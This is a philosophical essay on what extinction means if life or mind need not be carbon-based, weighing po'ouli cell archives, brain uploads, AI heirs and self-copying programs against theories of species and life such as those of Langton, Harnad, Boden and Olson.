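# What extinction means if life does not depend on its material

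## The question and four test cases

Extinction is the end of a species. Biologists date it to the death of the last living member, and writers on the long-term future use the same word for the end of humanity or of all life on Earth. Both uses assume that what ends is a population of bodies built from carbon chemistry, so extinction is complete when the last body dies. That assumption is less secure if a living thing, or a mind, could also exist as a computer program or in some other chemistry. Every body could then die while something with a fair claim to be the same species, civilisation or even people continued to exist.

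Frozen cells in San Diego already raise a mild form of the difficulty. They came from a po'ouli, a Hawaiian honeycreeper that lived in forests. By 2002 only three of the birds were known to be alive. A field team caught one of them, an old male, in September 2004, and he died in captivity on 26 November. According to the Maui Forest Bird Recovery Project, the other two were last seen around the time of his capture and never found again. A history by San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance describes a call to a researcher there, asking whether someone could receive the body and extract its cells. The cells survived. The Alliance's *New Study Finds Recovery Is Still Possible for Critically Endangered Hawaiian Honeycreeper* (2025) reports that they were the first viable material from an extinct species that anyone had frozen, and that researchers have since thawed one vial and sequenced the genome.

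The press release calls the po'ouli extinct, and most people would agree, but it is harder to say why. The bird may be extinct because no po'ouli is alive. Or it may be extinct because nobody has managed to produce birds from the material in the vials, in which case a better laboratory could change the answer even though nothing had happened to the po'ouli.

### Species, lineages and copies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* (2002) counts over twenty definitions of "species" in serious use among biologists. Most share the idea that a species is a group of organisms that evolves as a unit. Such a group forms a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants joined by reproduction or, for programs, by copying.

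A species might be a kind, like gold. Anything with the right atomic structure is gold, wherever and whenever it exists, so if all the gold in the universe vanished and a dying star later made more, gold would exist again. Alternatively, a species might be a historical individual, which is a particular thing with a beginning, an end and causally connected parts, like a single animal or the Roman Empire. The biologist Michael Ghiselin has defended this second view since 1974. In his view, an organism is a part of its species rather than a member of a class.

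The philosopher David Hull argued for the same view in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). He reasoned that natural selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on to their offspring. This requires contact between the generations, so they must form a chain that is continuous in space and time. If species are the things that evolve, they must therefore be connected historical objects, and an organism cannot belong to one just by resembling its members. The encyclopedia compares a species to a family, since a boy's best friend may look exactly like him without being his brother. By the same reasoning, a bird on another planet with exactly the same genes as the po'ouli would not be a po'ouli.

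This is the prevailing view, but it has opponents. Philip Kitcher treats species as sets of organisms and allows some of those sets to be unrestricted in space and time. Richard Boyd treats them as kinds based on clusters of shared properties and the mechanisms that keep those properties stable. In his theory, common descent is one of several such mechanisms, and similarity is the deciding criterion. The disagreement matters when a species ends, because a kind can have new members after a gap of any length, whereas it is at least doubtful that a historical individual can come back once its chain of descent has broken.

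Programs need a further distinction, between type and token. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the terms in 1906, and Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, explains them with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two word types and four word tokens. Likewise, a program is one type, a particular sequence of instructions, and its tokens are the files on disks and the running copies. Closing a window ends one running copy. Deleting every file and stopping every run leaves no tokens, but if the type is an abstract object, as most philosophers suppose, no one could delete it. So a person who insists that a lost program "still exists" may mean that a copy is running, that a copy is stored, or only that the abstract sequence exists. The same ambiguity affects a genome on a hard drive.

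Being of the same type is different from belonging to the same lineage. Two programmers who have never met can write the same ten lines, and their programs will be of the same type but have no common ancestor. A program that copies itself with occasional errors produces one lineage with many types.

### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of artificial life and uploading tend to conflate three claims. The first is that life is substrate-neutral, meaning that whether a thing is alive depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. The second is that mind or consciousness is substrate-neutral in the same sense. The third is that a particular person or species could change its material and remain the same person or species.

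Views of life can be more or less neutral about what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* finds no agreed definition of life and no prospect of one, with some definitions requiring a material basis and others only a function. NASA's working definition, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", allows for exotic chemistry, but the word "chemical" excludes software. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) treats the possible materials as a range from organic through inorganic to simulated and computational. It holds that we must first ask whether a given material can physically sustain the kind of organisation that living systems have, far from equilibrium. Someone who accepts this could accept life in an inorganic medium and still reject strong artificial life, the claim that some computer processes would be literally alive.

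There are two main camps on the nature of mind. Computational functionalists think of the mind as something like software that happens to run on a brain. Biological naturalists think that consciousness occurs only in the right sort of biological system. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports that scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious, but agree much less on why. The camps are also closer than their names suggest, since even the causal powers that biological naturalists care about might, in principle, occur in a different material, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats whether they can as an empirical question, and its own criteria for consciousness leave the dispute open.

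Life could be substrate-neutral even if mind were not. A bacterium is alive but, most people believe, feels nothing. A program might be alive in the same way even if consciousness required a biological brain. The reverse is also possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, whether or not it grows, feeds or reproduces. If life is necessarily chemical, such a system would be a mind that was not alive.

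Some biological naturalists would resist this last step because they hold that consciousness depends on being alive. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) replies that one could describe life itself in informational terms, as a self-maintaining individual made of any material, and then ask whether an artificial system could be one. If the naturalists are right, a conscious machine would have to be a living machine. But their view is a substantive theory about consciousness and does not follow from the meanings of "conscious" and "living".

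Identity is a separate matter. Suppose a scanner copies a woman's brain into a computer and leaves her unharmed. The copy may be conscious and, on a generous definition, alive, but the woman is still there, so there is a strong case that the copy is someone else. Life and mind could therefore both be independent of their material without anybody being able to move into a machine. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) takes roughly this position. It allows that a system without carbon that truly built and maintained itself would be a new instance of life and a candidate for having a mind, but it denies that a mind can be separated from the physical system in which it appears.

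Identity seems able to survive where neutrality fails. Someone who thinks that a person consists of memories and character could accept an emulation as the same person and still insist that life is chemistry. On that view, the person goes on but is no longer alive. The point is clearer for species. If Hull is right, an organism is human because of its descent, not its reason or sociability, so a baby born without the capacity for either is still human. Human descendants could replace their tissue with artificial parts, a little in each generation, and at some stage stop being conscious without anyone noticing. Even then, they might still belong to the lineage.

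### The end of what?

An existential risk is, roughly, the risk of an event that would end humanity or destroy most of the value of its future. Nobody can estimate such a risk, or decide what to spend on reducing it, without saying what must not end. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes: extinction, meaning the disappearance of every living *Homo sapiens*; an irreversible collapse of civilisation; and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while people were alive and prosperous. A world populated only by emulations would meet their wording for extinction. Whether humanity had also lost its influence there depends on who counts as humanity.

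Critch and Krueger (2020) ran into the same problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They chose human extinction as their subject because survival seemed relatively concrete and easy to agree on, but they conceded that even survival is open to debate. For example, people could disagree about whether humanity is extinct if no biological humans remain but emulations of them keep operating. They set the question aside because they suspected the answer would make little difference to most present approaches to safety, though they added that it could matter later.

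The answer can already matter for a forecast. A user named jzima asked on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2017, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, and about 1,800 forecasters have put the chance at 1%. The rules count only biological creatures that descend from people living around the year 2000 or could have children with them, and they explicitly exclude AIs and emulations. A forecaster who expected everyone to upload themselves in 2090 would therefore have to forecast extinction.

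### The four cases

Four imagined cases make the question exact enough to argue about.

In the archive case, every member of a species is dead. Its complete genetic data survive in a readable form, and so do frozen cells, but nobody has used either to produce a new organism. The nearest real example is the po'ouli, though its archive is incomplete. The zoo's vials hold the cells of one male, and only female birds carry the W chromosome, so even a perfect reading of those cells would leave that chromosome out.

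In the uploads case, emulations have replaced all biological humans. Each emulation is a program that reproduces the workings of one person's brain and is meant to keep that person's memories and character. Critch and Krueger trace the idea to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 described people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their own minds, and to Robin Hanson, who in 2016 imagined an economy in which copies of human minds, modified and selected for the purpose, do most of the work. The case does not stipulate that the emulations are conscious or that each one is the person whose brain it reproduces, so both claims have to be argued for.

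The artificial heirs have no such tie to individual people, and none of them is a copy of anyone's brain. Humans die out, and AI systems that learned from human languages, science and art carry on. In one version of the case the heirs are conscious and in the other they have no experience at all, but the two societies look the same to an outside observer. Some people already hope for something like this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments that public speakers make about AI risk, records the view that machines can carry Earth-originating life and the human legacy beyond the planet even if biological humans die.

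In the case of the unrelated programs, all organisms on Earth die, including all microbes. Some computers stay on, with a power supply that needs no upkeep, and self-copying programs eventually arise in them from random code. Nobody wrote these programs and no earlier program was designed to produce them, so they have no connection to the life that died out.

Apart from its power supply, this case resembles experiments that have already been run. Older work in digital evolution, such as Tierra and Avida, began with a self-copying "ancestor" written by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that began with random programs instead. The team filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a simple language that lets a program overwrite itself and its neighbour. The computer repeatedly picked two programs,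 joined them end to end, ran the result, then split it in half and returned both halves to the soup. No rule rewarded copying, but self-copying programs took hold within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. In one self-copying program that the team examined, a loop copied a single instruction on each pass, reading forwards and writing backwards. This reversed the copy, but the copy still matched the original because the program was a palindrome.

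Later work by the same group has changed the explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector for individual self-copiers in *BFF*. They found that the first one appeared after about 5 million tested programs when programs interacted, against about 29 million when the computer drew strings of bytes uniformly at random. When they drew the bytes from a better-chosen distribution, fewer than 100,000 were enough. Interaction therefore lets self-copiers spread, but it is not an especially good way of finding them. Self-copying programs can also develop other functions. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes populations that began as random code and came to copy themselves and solve set mathematical tasks, although the experimenters favoured the solvers by letting them interact more often.

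*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) observes that in systems of this sort, most of the copying machinery lies outside the program, in the interpreter or virtual machine that carries out its instructions. People designed that machinery, including the command that copies a byte. "No inherited design" therefore describes only the programs' code, which does not descend from any organism or human-written program.

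## Whether programs and machines could be alive

If the unrelated programs are alive, life on Earth continues after the last microbe dies, but if they are not, the planet is dead even though the computers are still running. The same question arises for the uploads and the artificial heirs, although people more often ask whether they would be conscious.

The best-known case for living programs comes from Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life, the field that tries to recreate biological processes in computers and other media. Langton, in *Artificial Life*, starts from a difficulty in biology. Every known organism uses carbon chemistry and shares the same distant ancestry, so biologists cannot easily separate what any living thing must be like from what merely happened to be true here. He proposed to make more examples, and he thought computers were a good place to make them. His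 argument has three premises:

1. Whether something is alive depends on how its matter is organised, and not on what the matter is.
2. The same organisation can occur in many materials.
3. A suitably programmed computer can have that organisation, as opposed to merely describing it.

If all three are true, some computer processes would be alive, as strong artificial life claims. Langton thought the candidates for life were the structures that interact inside a computer, not the computer itself, which he regarded as laboratory equipment, like a culture dish. He also warned against describing life as a computation.

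### Testing the premises

A weak form of the first premise is hard to deny. A bird that died a minute ago contains almost exactly the atoms it had when it was alive, so their arrangement and activity must make the difference. But this shows only that organisation is necessary, and life might also require particular materials. If, as Langton argues, a single example of life cannot show that carbon is essential, it cannot show that carbon is incidental either. New examples cannot settle the question on their own, because someone has to decide that a program is alive before it counts as one. In *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life*, Bedau (1992) describes researchers starting from a rough idea of life, building models on it, and revising the idea in light of what the models do. Research would probably proceed this way, but revising an idea of life is partly a decision about how to use the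 word.

Langton based the second premise on the history of machines. In the early twentieth century, logicians defined what a procedure is without mentioning any mechanism, which separated a machine's logical form from its material. The mathematician John von Neumann then did something similar for reproduction. He imagined a machine floating on a pond among loose parts. Given a description of any machine, it finds the parts and builds that machine. Given a description of itself, it builds another like itself, but the offspring has no description and so cannot reproduce. Von Neumann therefore added a device that copies the description and attaches the copy to the offspring. The machine now uses one description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. He later rebuilt the scheme without physical parts, on a grid of cells with 29 possible states each. Biologists later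 found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

So at least one activity of living things has a logic that does not depend on its chemistry, but the materials that could support life might still be few. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, points out that carbon may be the only element that forms enough stable and complex molecules. She also cites Eric Drexler's argument that even an alien biochemistry would have to resemble ours in certain ways, for example by using molecules that diffuse freely and fit together by shape.

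Von Neumann acknowledged that by taking the parts as given, his method avoided explaining how real molecules make up those parts, which is half of the problem and perhaps the more important half. Langton replied that whether this matters depends on the question. The omission is acceptable when asking how lifelike behaviour can arise from simple interactions, but the missing half may be what matters when asking whether a thing is alive, since organisms make their own parts.

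The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Langton observed that a computer has no particular behaviour of its own and becomes whatever machine its program specifies. This is true of some machines. A laptop running a calculator program does add, but a laptop running a detailed model of a washing machine does not wash clothes. Langton's argument requires life to be more like adding than like washing.

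*The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* (Olson, 1997) also quotes a shorter argument from Langton, that any list of criteria broad enough to cover all known organisms will also cover some computer processes. Taken literally, this is false, since NASA's definition, which requires life to be chemical, covers all known organisms but no software. Langton could reply that the word "chemical" has no principle behind it and only describes the life we have found so far. It is reasonable to ask for such a principle, and his critics have tried to supply one.

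### Simulated furnaces and real proofs

Functionalists about the mind define a mental state by its causes and effects, so anything whose parts play the same causal roles has the same state. Thomas Hobbes, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a forerunner of functionalism, asked in 1651 why automata moved by springs and wheels should not have "an artificial life". Elliott Sober took up the comparison between mind and life in *Learning from functionalism* (2010, first published in 1992). He began by separating two roles for computers in biology. In the first, a biologist uses a computer to work out what a model implies, as she might use a pencil or a slide rule. This is no reason to think the computer is alive, just as a computer that calculates the stresses on a bridge is not a bridge. In the second role, which is controversial, the program itself is supposed to be alive.

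Functionalism helps Langton only in part, because it supports the first two premises but leaves the third open. A functionalist about life allows a living thing to be made of any material, provided it performs the functions of life. If those functions include taking in matter and building a body, a functionalist will accept a body made of steel but not a calculation about one.

Stevan Harnad thinks the third claim is false. In a paper also called *Artificial Life*, Harnad (1993) points out that a simulated furnace is not hot. A simulation of the solar system could predict every planet's position far into the future, but it would contain no gravity and nothing in it would orbit. Its symbols stand for planets only because people interpret them that way.

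Langton asked Harnad to suppose that a program encoded the conditions of the early Earth and the right mechanisms of evolution. It might evolve microbes, then mammals, and eventually a Langton and a Harnad having this same conversation. If every property of the real biosphere had a counterpart in the program, how could Harnad deny that the virtual creatures were alive? Harnad accepted the supposition but still denied that the creatures would be alive. He argued that a description can match its object point for point and still be a description, though this is harder to see when the description is a running program.

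He also thought that life was an easier case than mind. A complete physical account of a living thing leaves nothing further to ask, whereas even a complete physical account of a creature with a mind seems to leave open whether it feels anything. Life is then an ordinary physical phenomenon, like heat or planetary motion, and simulating it should no more create life than simulating planetary motion moves a planet.

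Some simulations do produce the real thing. Bedau notes that a program that improvises jazz seems to produce real jazz and that a theorem-prover produces real proofs, though he agrees that a hurricane in a weather model is not a hurricane. Life may resemble the hurricane in some respects and the jazz or the proofs in others. When a program in a digital soup copies itself, the bytes in one region of memory physically come to match those in another, whether or not anyone interprets them. By contrast, a simulated rabbit eats simulated grass only if someone reads the symbols that way. Brian Keeley made a related point about a program modelled on Tierra, an early digital-evolution system. In a passage that Olson quotes, he wrote that the program's biological behaviour comes from the physical properties of the computer, which is a machine and not some "purely computational system".

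Harnad's objection therefore succeeds against simulated animals but is much weaker against digital organisms, because copying, variation and selection can actually occur in a computer. These organisms do not feed or grow, however, and perhaps no program can.

### What metabolism requires

Margaret Boden accepts that one can describe in abstract terms most of the properties people associate with life, such as self-organisation, reproduction and adaptation. She makes an exception for metabolism, and distinguishes three things the word might mean.

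*Energy dependence* means only that a thing needs energy to exist and persist. A running program meets this condition, since it stops when its computer loses power.

*Energy packets* are finite supplies of energy that belong to an individual, which uses them to power its behaviour and dies when it can get no more. Around 1950 the researcher Grey Walter built two small robots with energy packets, Elmer and Elsie, which moved around the floor and broke off to recharge their batteries. Many programs give their creatures an energy level that rises when they eat and falls when they fight, but this level is a number that doesn't power anything.

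Biologists normally use "metabolism" to mean *self-building*. An organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and repair its own body. This involves storing and converting energy, making new molecules and getting rid of waste.

| Meaning of metabolism | Running program | Robot like Elmer or Elsie | Self-maintaining system with another chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy dependence | Passes | Passes | Passes |
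| Energy packets | Fails, has only simulated ones | Passes | Passes |
| Self-building | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Boden tests her view on the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, a favourable case for artificial life. Its inhabitants, called norns, had genes that set up a "brain" of about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections. They also had a biochemistry of 255 substances, with reactions that modelled glucose metabolism, toxins and antibodies. The main designer, Steve Grand, considered the norns primitive forms of life, and some players mourned them. But the game contained no actual glucose, so by the self-building standard norns do not metabolise, just as Harnad's simulated furnace does not burn.

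Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had reached a similar conclusion from a different theory. They defined a living thing by autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes keeps making the components that carry out those processes, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings. In the 1970s Milan Zeleny wrote a program in which about twenty rules governed simple "molecules" on a grid. The molecules formed a membrane, which trapped a catalyst inside and closed up again when it broke. The program met the abstract definition, but Maturana and Varela also required the self-production to take place in physical space, so neither they nor Zeleny thought the program was alive.

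Boden considers the objection that we could simply drop metabolism from the list, and answers that nobody has given an independent reason to do so. She argues that biology and biochemistry have made metabolism look more central, and that the only motive for dropping it is a prior conviction that life must be abstract, which is the point in dispute. This is a fair argument about the burden of proof, but it does not show that metabolism is essential.

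A defender of digital life could give the kind of reason she asks for by arguing that copying may do the same job as metabolism. Metabolism matters because it keeps an organism in existence while everything around it decays, and a digital organism stays in existence by making copies faster than errors and rivals can destroy them. This is the best reply available, but it is only half convincing, because copying protects the programs against the loss of individual copies but not against the decay of the memory chips on which every copy depends. The programs in the fourth case also have a power supply that needs no upkeep, so they never have to work for the energy that keeps them in existence. Whether that disqualifies them from being alive depends on what we value in the concept of life, which no experiment on the programs would settle.

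Boden's standard allows metabolism to pause. She describes a frozen spore that could metabolise again in the right conditions as being in suspended animation rather than dead. Maturana and Varela were stricter and held that a system that loses its autopoiesis has died. These two views leave it unclear whether the frozen cells in the archive case are dead, and a paused program would raise the same difficulty.

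None of these critics argues that life requires carbon. Boden denies that present-day robots are alive, because they do not build their own bodies, but she would accept a self-maintaining system with an exotic biochemistry. Harnad rules out only life that is purely computational. He accepts that people might make living things from radically different materials, and his objection does not cover systems that physically obey the same differential equations as organisms instead of just manipulating discrete symbols. In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (1994), Harnad asks how closely an artificial system would have to match natural life to be alive. He suggests that a match close enough to satisfy natural selection would probably do, but leaves open whether that would mean copying life molecule by molecule. For these critics, making a living robot or a new living chemistry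 is an engineering problem, but a program could not be alive even in principle.

### What the living thing would be

Eric Olson asks what someone is pointing at when they point at a moving shape on a monitor and call it alive. He considers several answers and concludes that only one is defensible.

Olson argues that a living thing in a computer could not be an abstract pattern of information, like a program type as opposed to its copies, because living things grow, metabolise and die, while abstract patterns never change. A programmer who corrupts a file alters only that copy. He adds that even if patterns could be alive, there would be two living things wherever there is an elephant, the elephant's pattern and the physical animal. By the same reasoning, every living pattern in a computer should come with a living physical object that has the pattern, so the pattern view also leads to a claim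 about hardware.

The living thing might instead be an electronic process. Olson replies that an elephant's metabolism is also a process, and is at least as complex as anything in a computer. If complex processes are alive, then both the elephant and its metabolism are alive, and we again have two living things where we thought there was one. An elephant's metabolism also cannot exist without an elephant. If the cases are alike, a living process in a computer requires a living object made of the computer's parts.

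The remaining possibility is that the organism is part of the computer's hardware. It would be a spidery thing of metal and silicon, with a weight and a location, and it would leave a corpse of wiring when its program stopped. Olson finds this strange but not obviously absurd, because chemical activity unites lifeless atoms into a bacterium, and electronic activity of similar complexity might unite some of the atoms in a computer into an organism.

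Some enthusiasts had another idea, that the creatures inhabit a virtual world with its own laws of nature. Olson compares this with supposing that Tolkien created a planet of real hobbits by writing about them. A program gives far more detail than a novel, and it produces a definite result for any starting conditions one chooses. But extra detail does not make a description true of anything, and if anything makes it less likely to be true.

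Olson's argument against processes is the most open to attack. It assumes that an elephant and its living activity are two different things. But an elephant replaces much of its matter over the years, so one might say that the elephant is an activity through which matter passes. There would then be only one elephant, and it would weigh five tons because the matter in it does. A living program could be an electronic activity in the same sense. This view also avoids an awkward feature of Olson's spidery organism. One processor can serve thousands of programs in turn, so their supposed bodies would have to share the same silicon.

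Even on this reply, life still depends on matter, because an activity has to happen somewhere and stops if its hardware stops. On either account, only a particular instance (a token) could be alive, not the kind it belongs to (a type). A program with no running or stored copy is therefore not alive.

### Self-copying programs from random code

These arguments mention digital organisms, but most of the examples available in the 1990s descended from a self-copier that somebody had designed, as in Tierra. Among the exceptions were self-copying Lisp programs that John Koza had found by random search, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* records. In the 2024 experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copiers that nobody had designed took over in 40% of runs, which made such cases much harder to ignore.

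Its language has ten instructions. They move two pointers along the tape that holds both programs, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code. The other byte values are not instructions.

It is hard to recognise a self-copier in such a soup. It may copy only the part of itself that matters, or it may reproduce through an intermediate. The team looked instead for the effect on the soup as a whole, with a measure that they called high-order entropy:

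high-order entropy = H − K/n

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes (how varied they are), n is the length of the whole string, and K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would output it. In random noise, H and K/n nearly cancel because no program shorter than the noise will reproduce it. In a soup full of copies of one varied program, H stays fairly high while K/n falls sharply, so the measure rises sharply. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the team estimated it by compressing the soup with an ordinary file compressor and measuring the resulting size.

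They also adapted a method from biology, where researchers follow radioactive tracers through a body. They gave each byte a label recording where and when it first appeared, and the label travelled with the byte whenever a program copied it. A soup began with about eight million different labels. Without a takeover, the number gradually fell to around three million, while a takeover left a few labels nearly everywhere. In one run, they used the labels to trace the first self-copier to the tape where it had appeared after about 2,350 rounds.

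To test whether some soups might have simply contained a self-copier from the start, the team ran 1,000 random soups for only 128 rounds, and just three showed a takeover. To check whether 128 rounds were enough, they also planted one handwritten self-copier in each of 1,000 soups. It took over within 128 rounds in 22% of them. In another set, they switched off random mutation and fixed the order of pairings in advance, so that nothing random entered after the start. Takeovers still occurred in about half of those soups.

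Later figures from Knierim and colleagues allow a rough check. If one uniformly random program in 29 million is a self-copier, about one starting soup in 220 should contain one. If 22% of those take over, there should be about one early takeover in 1,000 soups. The team saw three, which is close enough given that the two studies used slightly different versions of the language. Self-copiers present by chance at the start therefore explain very little of the 40%.

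The newer study also clarifies that the 2024 measure detects takeovers but misses any self-copier that appears and dies out. To detect self-copiers directly, Knierim and colleagues ran a candidate program beside random bytes, took what it had written there, ran that beside fresh random bytes, and continued for five generations in nine separate lines. A program counted as a self-copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes were reliably preserved. With this test, they found that self-copiers still appeared when programs were blocked from assembling longer pieces out of copied fragments, but did not spread. The first self-copier and the takeover are therefore different events, and anyone dating the origin of digital life has to choose between them.

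The results do not hold for every kind of computer. In a version of the language Forth, self-copiers took over nearly every soup within 1,000 rounds. On an emulated Z80, a real processor chip, one generation of self-copiers displaced another, and some formed groups that resembled a symbiosis. But SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, produced no self-copiers in billions of executions. The shortest one the team could write in it was 60 bytes. Even a variant that allowed a 25-byte self-copier produced none by itself, although planted ones spread readily. The length of the simplest self-copier seems to matter a great deal, though the team suspects it is not the only factor.

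Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treat the rise of self-copiers as the transition from "pre-life" to life, because a system's behaviour changes sharply at that point whatever it is made of. This is a sensible marker for studying origins, but self-copying is far too weak to be a sufficient condition for being alive, since it would be odd to call some self-copiers organisms. Their version of Forth has a one-byte program that copies itself, and in earlier work by Walter Fontana whole soups filled up with the identity function, which returns whatever it receives.

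The events after the takeover make a better case for calling the programs alive. Variants in the Forth soups went on competing long after the first one had spread. In Tierra, some programs lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours instead, as parasites do. Digital populations can also die out. In Coreworld, an earlier system, researchers planted a fairly complex self-copier, and errors in its copying eventually destroyed it. These are real instances of inheritance, variation and selection, which many biologists would include in a definition of life. Boden also has reservations about defining life by evolution, because the basic living thing would then be a population and not an animal or a tree, and the status of a sterile mule would be doubtful. Moreover, no program in these soups builds or repairs the machine it runs on.

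### Sixty-eight definitions

Whether programs and machines could be alive may depend on how life is defined. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and engineering to define life in about three sentences. All had published work relevant to the nature of life. The team analysed 68 answers, 41 of them from people working in the United States, and the journal *Biological Theory* published the analysis in 2026.

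Three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) then each rated every pair of definitions from −1 (fundamentally opposed) to 1 (aligned), and the team averaged 18 ratings per pair. An algorithm grouped the definitions by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, stopping when further merging would have joined clearly different ideas. This gave eight clusters, with an average similarity of 0.51 within clusters and 0.15 between them.

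Individual models, however, produced between 7 and 11 clusters, and the membership also varied, so the figure of eight is not a finding about life. In the supplementary files, one grouping puts Chris Adami, who works on digital evolution, with eight others under "Informational Emergence", and another puts him with only two others under "Self-Replicating Systems". The models also wrote these titles. Philip Ball, one of the 68 respondents, explained in The New World that the axes of the resulting map have no obvious meaning, though the map does show how far apart the respondents are.

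The researchers' hand sorting is more useful here. They found themes of energy or thermodynamics in 18 definitions and of material composition in eight. Two definitions had both, so 44 of the 68 mention neither. Not all of those 44 people would count programs as alive, since some object to defining life at all and others may have taken a body for granted. But definitions that plainly exclude software are less common among these experts than Boden's confidence might suggest. One cluster's summary begins by describing life as "a persistent dynamic pattern", which is close to the view, resisted by Olson, that organisms are processes.

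The sample limits what the survey can show. The team picked the respondents by hand, several of them work on artificial life, and two are among the study's authors, including Agüera y Arcas, who also led the 2024 experiment. Different respondents could have produced different proportions. The survey does show that informed people disagree about the features that would decide the case of the unrelated programs. 54% of the definitions treat life as a matter of degree, and if they are right, the question of whether the programs are alive may not have a yes-or-no answer.

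### What survives the objections

Langton's argument does not prove that programs can be alive, because its third premise is true of copying and evolving but false of building a body. The conclusion therefore depends on which of these life requires. If physical things need only copy themselves with inherited variation and evolve to be alive, then some running programs are alive. If they must also build and maintain their own bodies, no program in these experiments is alive, but a machine or an unfamiliar chemistry that did so would be. In either case, carbon is not essential to life, and an abstract sequence of instructions is not alive.

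The unrelated programs meet the first condition once they begin to evolve, but they fail the second. The uploads are in a weaker position than people tend to assume, because an emulation of a brain need not copy itself or evolve, and it does not build a body. It could therefore fail both conditions even if it had a mind. The artificial heirs might do better than either. Even if no single AI system made its own parts, a society of machines that mined ore, made chips and repaired its power stations would collectively build and maintain the material it depended on. Maturana and Varela were willing to apply autopoiesis to societies in the abstract, though they did not think this made a society an organism. Someone who insists on self-building would have to decide whether an industrial system can be alive when none of its members is.

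## When a species counts as extinct: dead members or lost information

In *The nature of extinction*, Delord (2007) denies that the extinction of a species is simply analogous to the death of an animal, and distinguishes three senses of "extinct". As Finkelman explains them in *On the Death of Species*, a species is functionally extinct when it no longer contributes to the processes of its ecosystem, demographically extinct when it has no living members, and informationally extinct when the information needed to produce new members has vanished. Delord calls this last kind "final" extinction.

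The last known thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, froze to death in Hobart Zoo on 7 September 1936, after a keeper locked him out of his shelter. The species became demographically extinct that day, but Finkelman argues in *Of Endlings* that it was already functionally extinct the day before, because a single animal cannot keep a species evolving. Researchers have since read DNA from preserved thylacines, so some of the species' information has outlasted the animals. The difference between functional and demographic extinction can matter in practice. Biologists had declared the Pinta Island tortoise functionally extinct while its last member, Lonesome George, was still alive, but conservationists kept trying to breed from him.

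A species can also end without its line dying out. In phyletic extinction, also called pseudoextinction, a population changes so much over many generations that its later members belong to a new species. The old species then has no living members, so it counts as demographically extinct, even though every generation left offspring. Mutation and selection gradually changed the information, so there was no single moment when it disappeared.

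### Dormant plants and frozen cells

Demographic extinction is surprisingly hard to define, though it may sound like the plain meaning of the word. Odenbaugh, in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*, begins with a dictionary of ecology that defines a species as extinct if it has no living members. His counterexample is the narrow-leafed campion, a flowering plant. Researchers grew fertile plants from 30,000-year-old campion fruit tissue they had found in the Siberian permafrost. The campion still grows in Siberia, but if all the modern plants had died before anyone found the tissue, the species would have been extinct by the dictionary's definition, although it was only dormant. The same would be true of a plant that survived only as seeds in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault.

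Odenbaugh prefers the paleobiologist Michael Hannah's definition, that a species goes extinct when its last member dies. A dormant seed has not died, so its species is not extinct. The definition works well for seeds but less well for the campion, because the researchers started with pieces of fruit, which are only parts of a plant. If living tissue is enough to keep a species in existence, the po'ouli is not extinct either.

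Ben Novak, who is trying to bring back the passenger pigeon, suggests that single cells capable of giving rise to new organisms could count as members of an "evolutionary torpid species". Finkelman notes that researchers have kept a mouse's nerve cells alive after the mouse died, and nobody thinks the mouse is therefore still alive. If surviving cells do not amount to a surviving mouse, it is unclear why they should amount to a surviving species. One could answer that a species, unlike a mouse, can survive through any member, including a clone grown from the cells. But a cell that could become an animal with enough help is not yet an animal, so the species has no members until someone grows the clone.

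In 1991 Alastair Gunn considered the argument that no technology could ever bring back an extinct species. If "extinct" means that a species will never again have members, its return is impossible by definition. Odenbaugh replies that if anyone did bring a species back, we would have been wrong to call it extinct. Biologists have made such mistakes before. In 2020 a team in Borneo found a black-browed babbler, a bird nobody had recorded for 170 years.

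One objection to this reply is that we could never declare a species extinct, because somebody might one day revive almost any of them. Odenbaugh answers that DNA decays. Even in the best conditions, he says, nobody can extract information from it after about 1.5 million years, so we can be sure that species that disappeared longer ago than that are gone for good.

Odenbaugh's answer still lets us call the dinosaurs extinct, but not the species that conservationists worry about, which all died out recently. It also assumes that the information stays in the DNA. If someone saves a genome as a computer file, and others keep copying the file before the disks wear out, that time limit no longer applies. The comparison with the babbler has a weakness too, because babblers had been alive in Borneo all along. If a laboratory hatched a po'ouli in 2060, his reply would imply that the species had not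 been extinct in 2026, when, as far as anyone knows, no po'ouli was alive.

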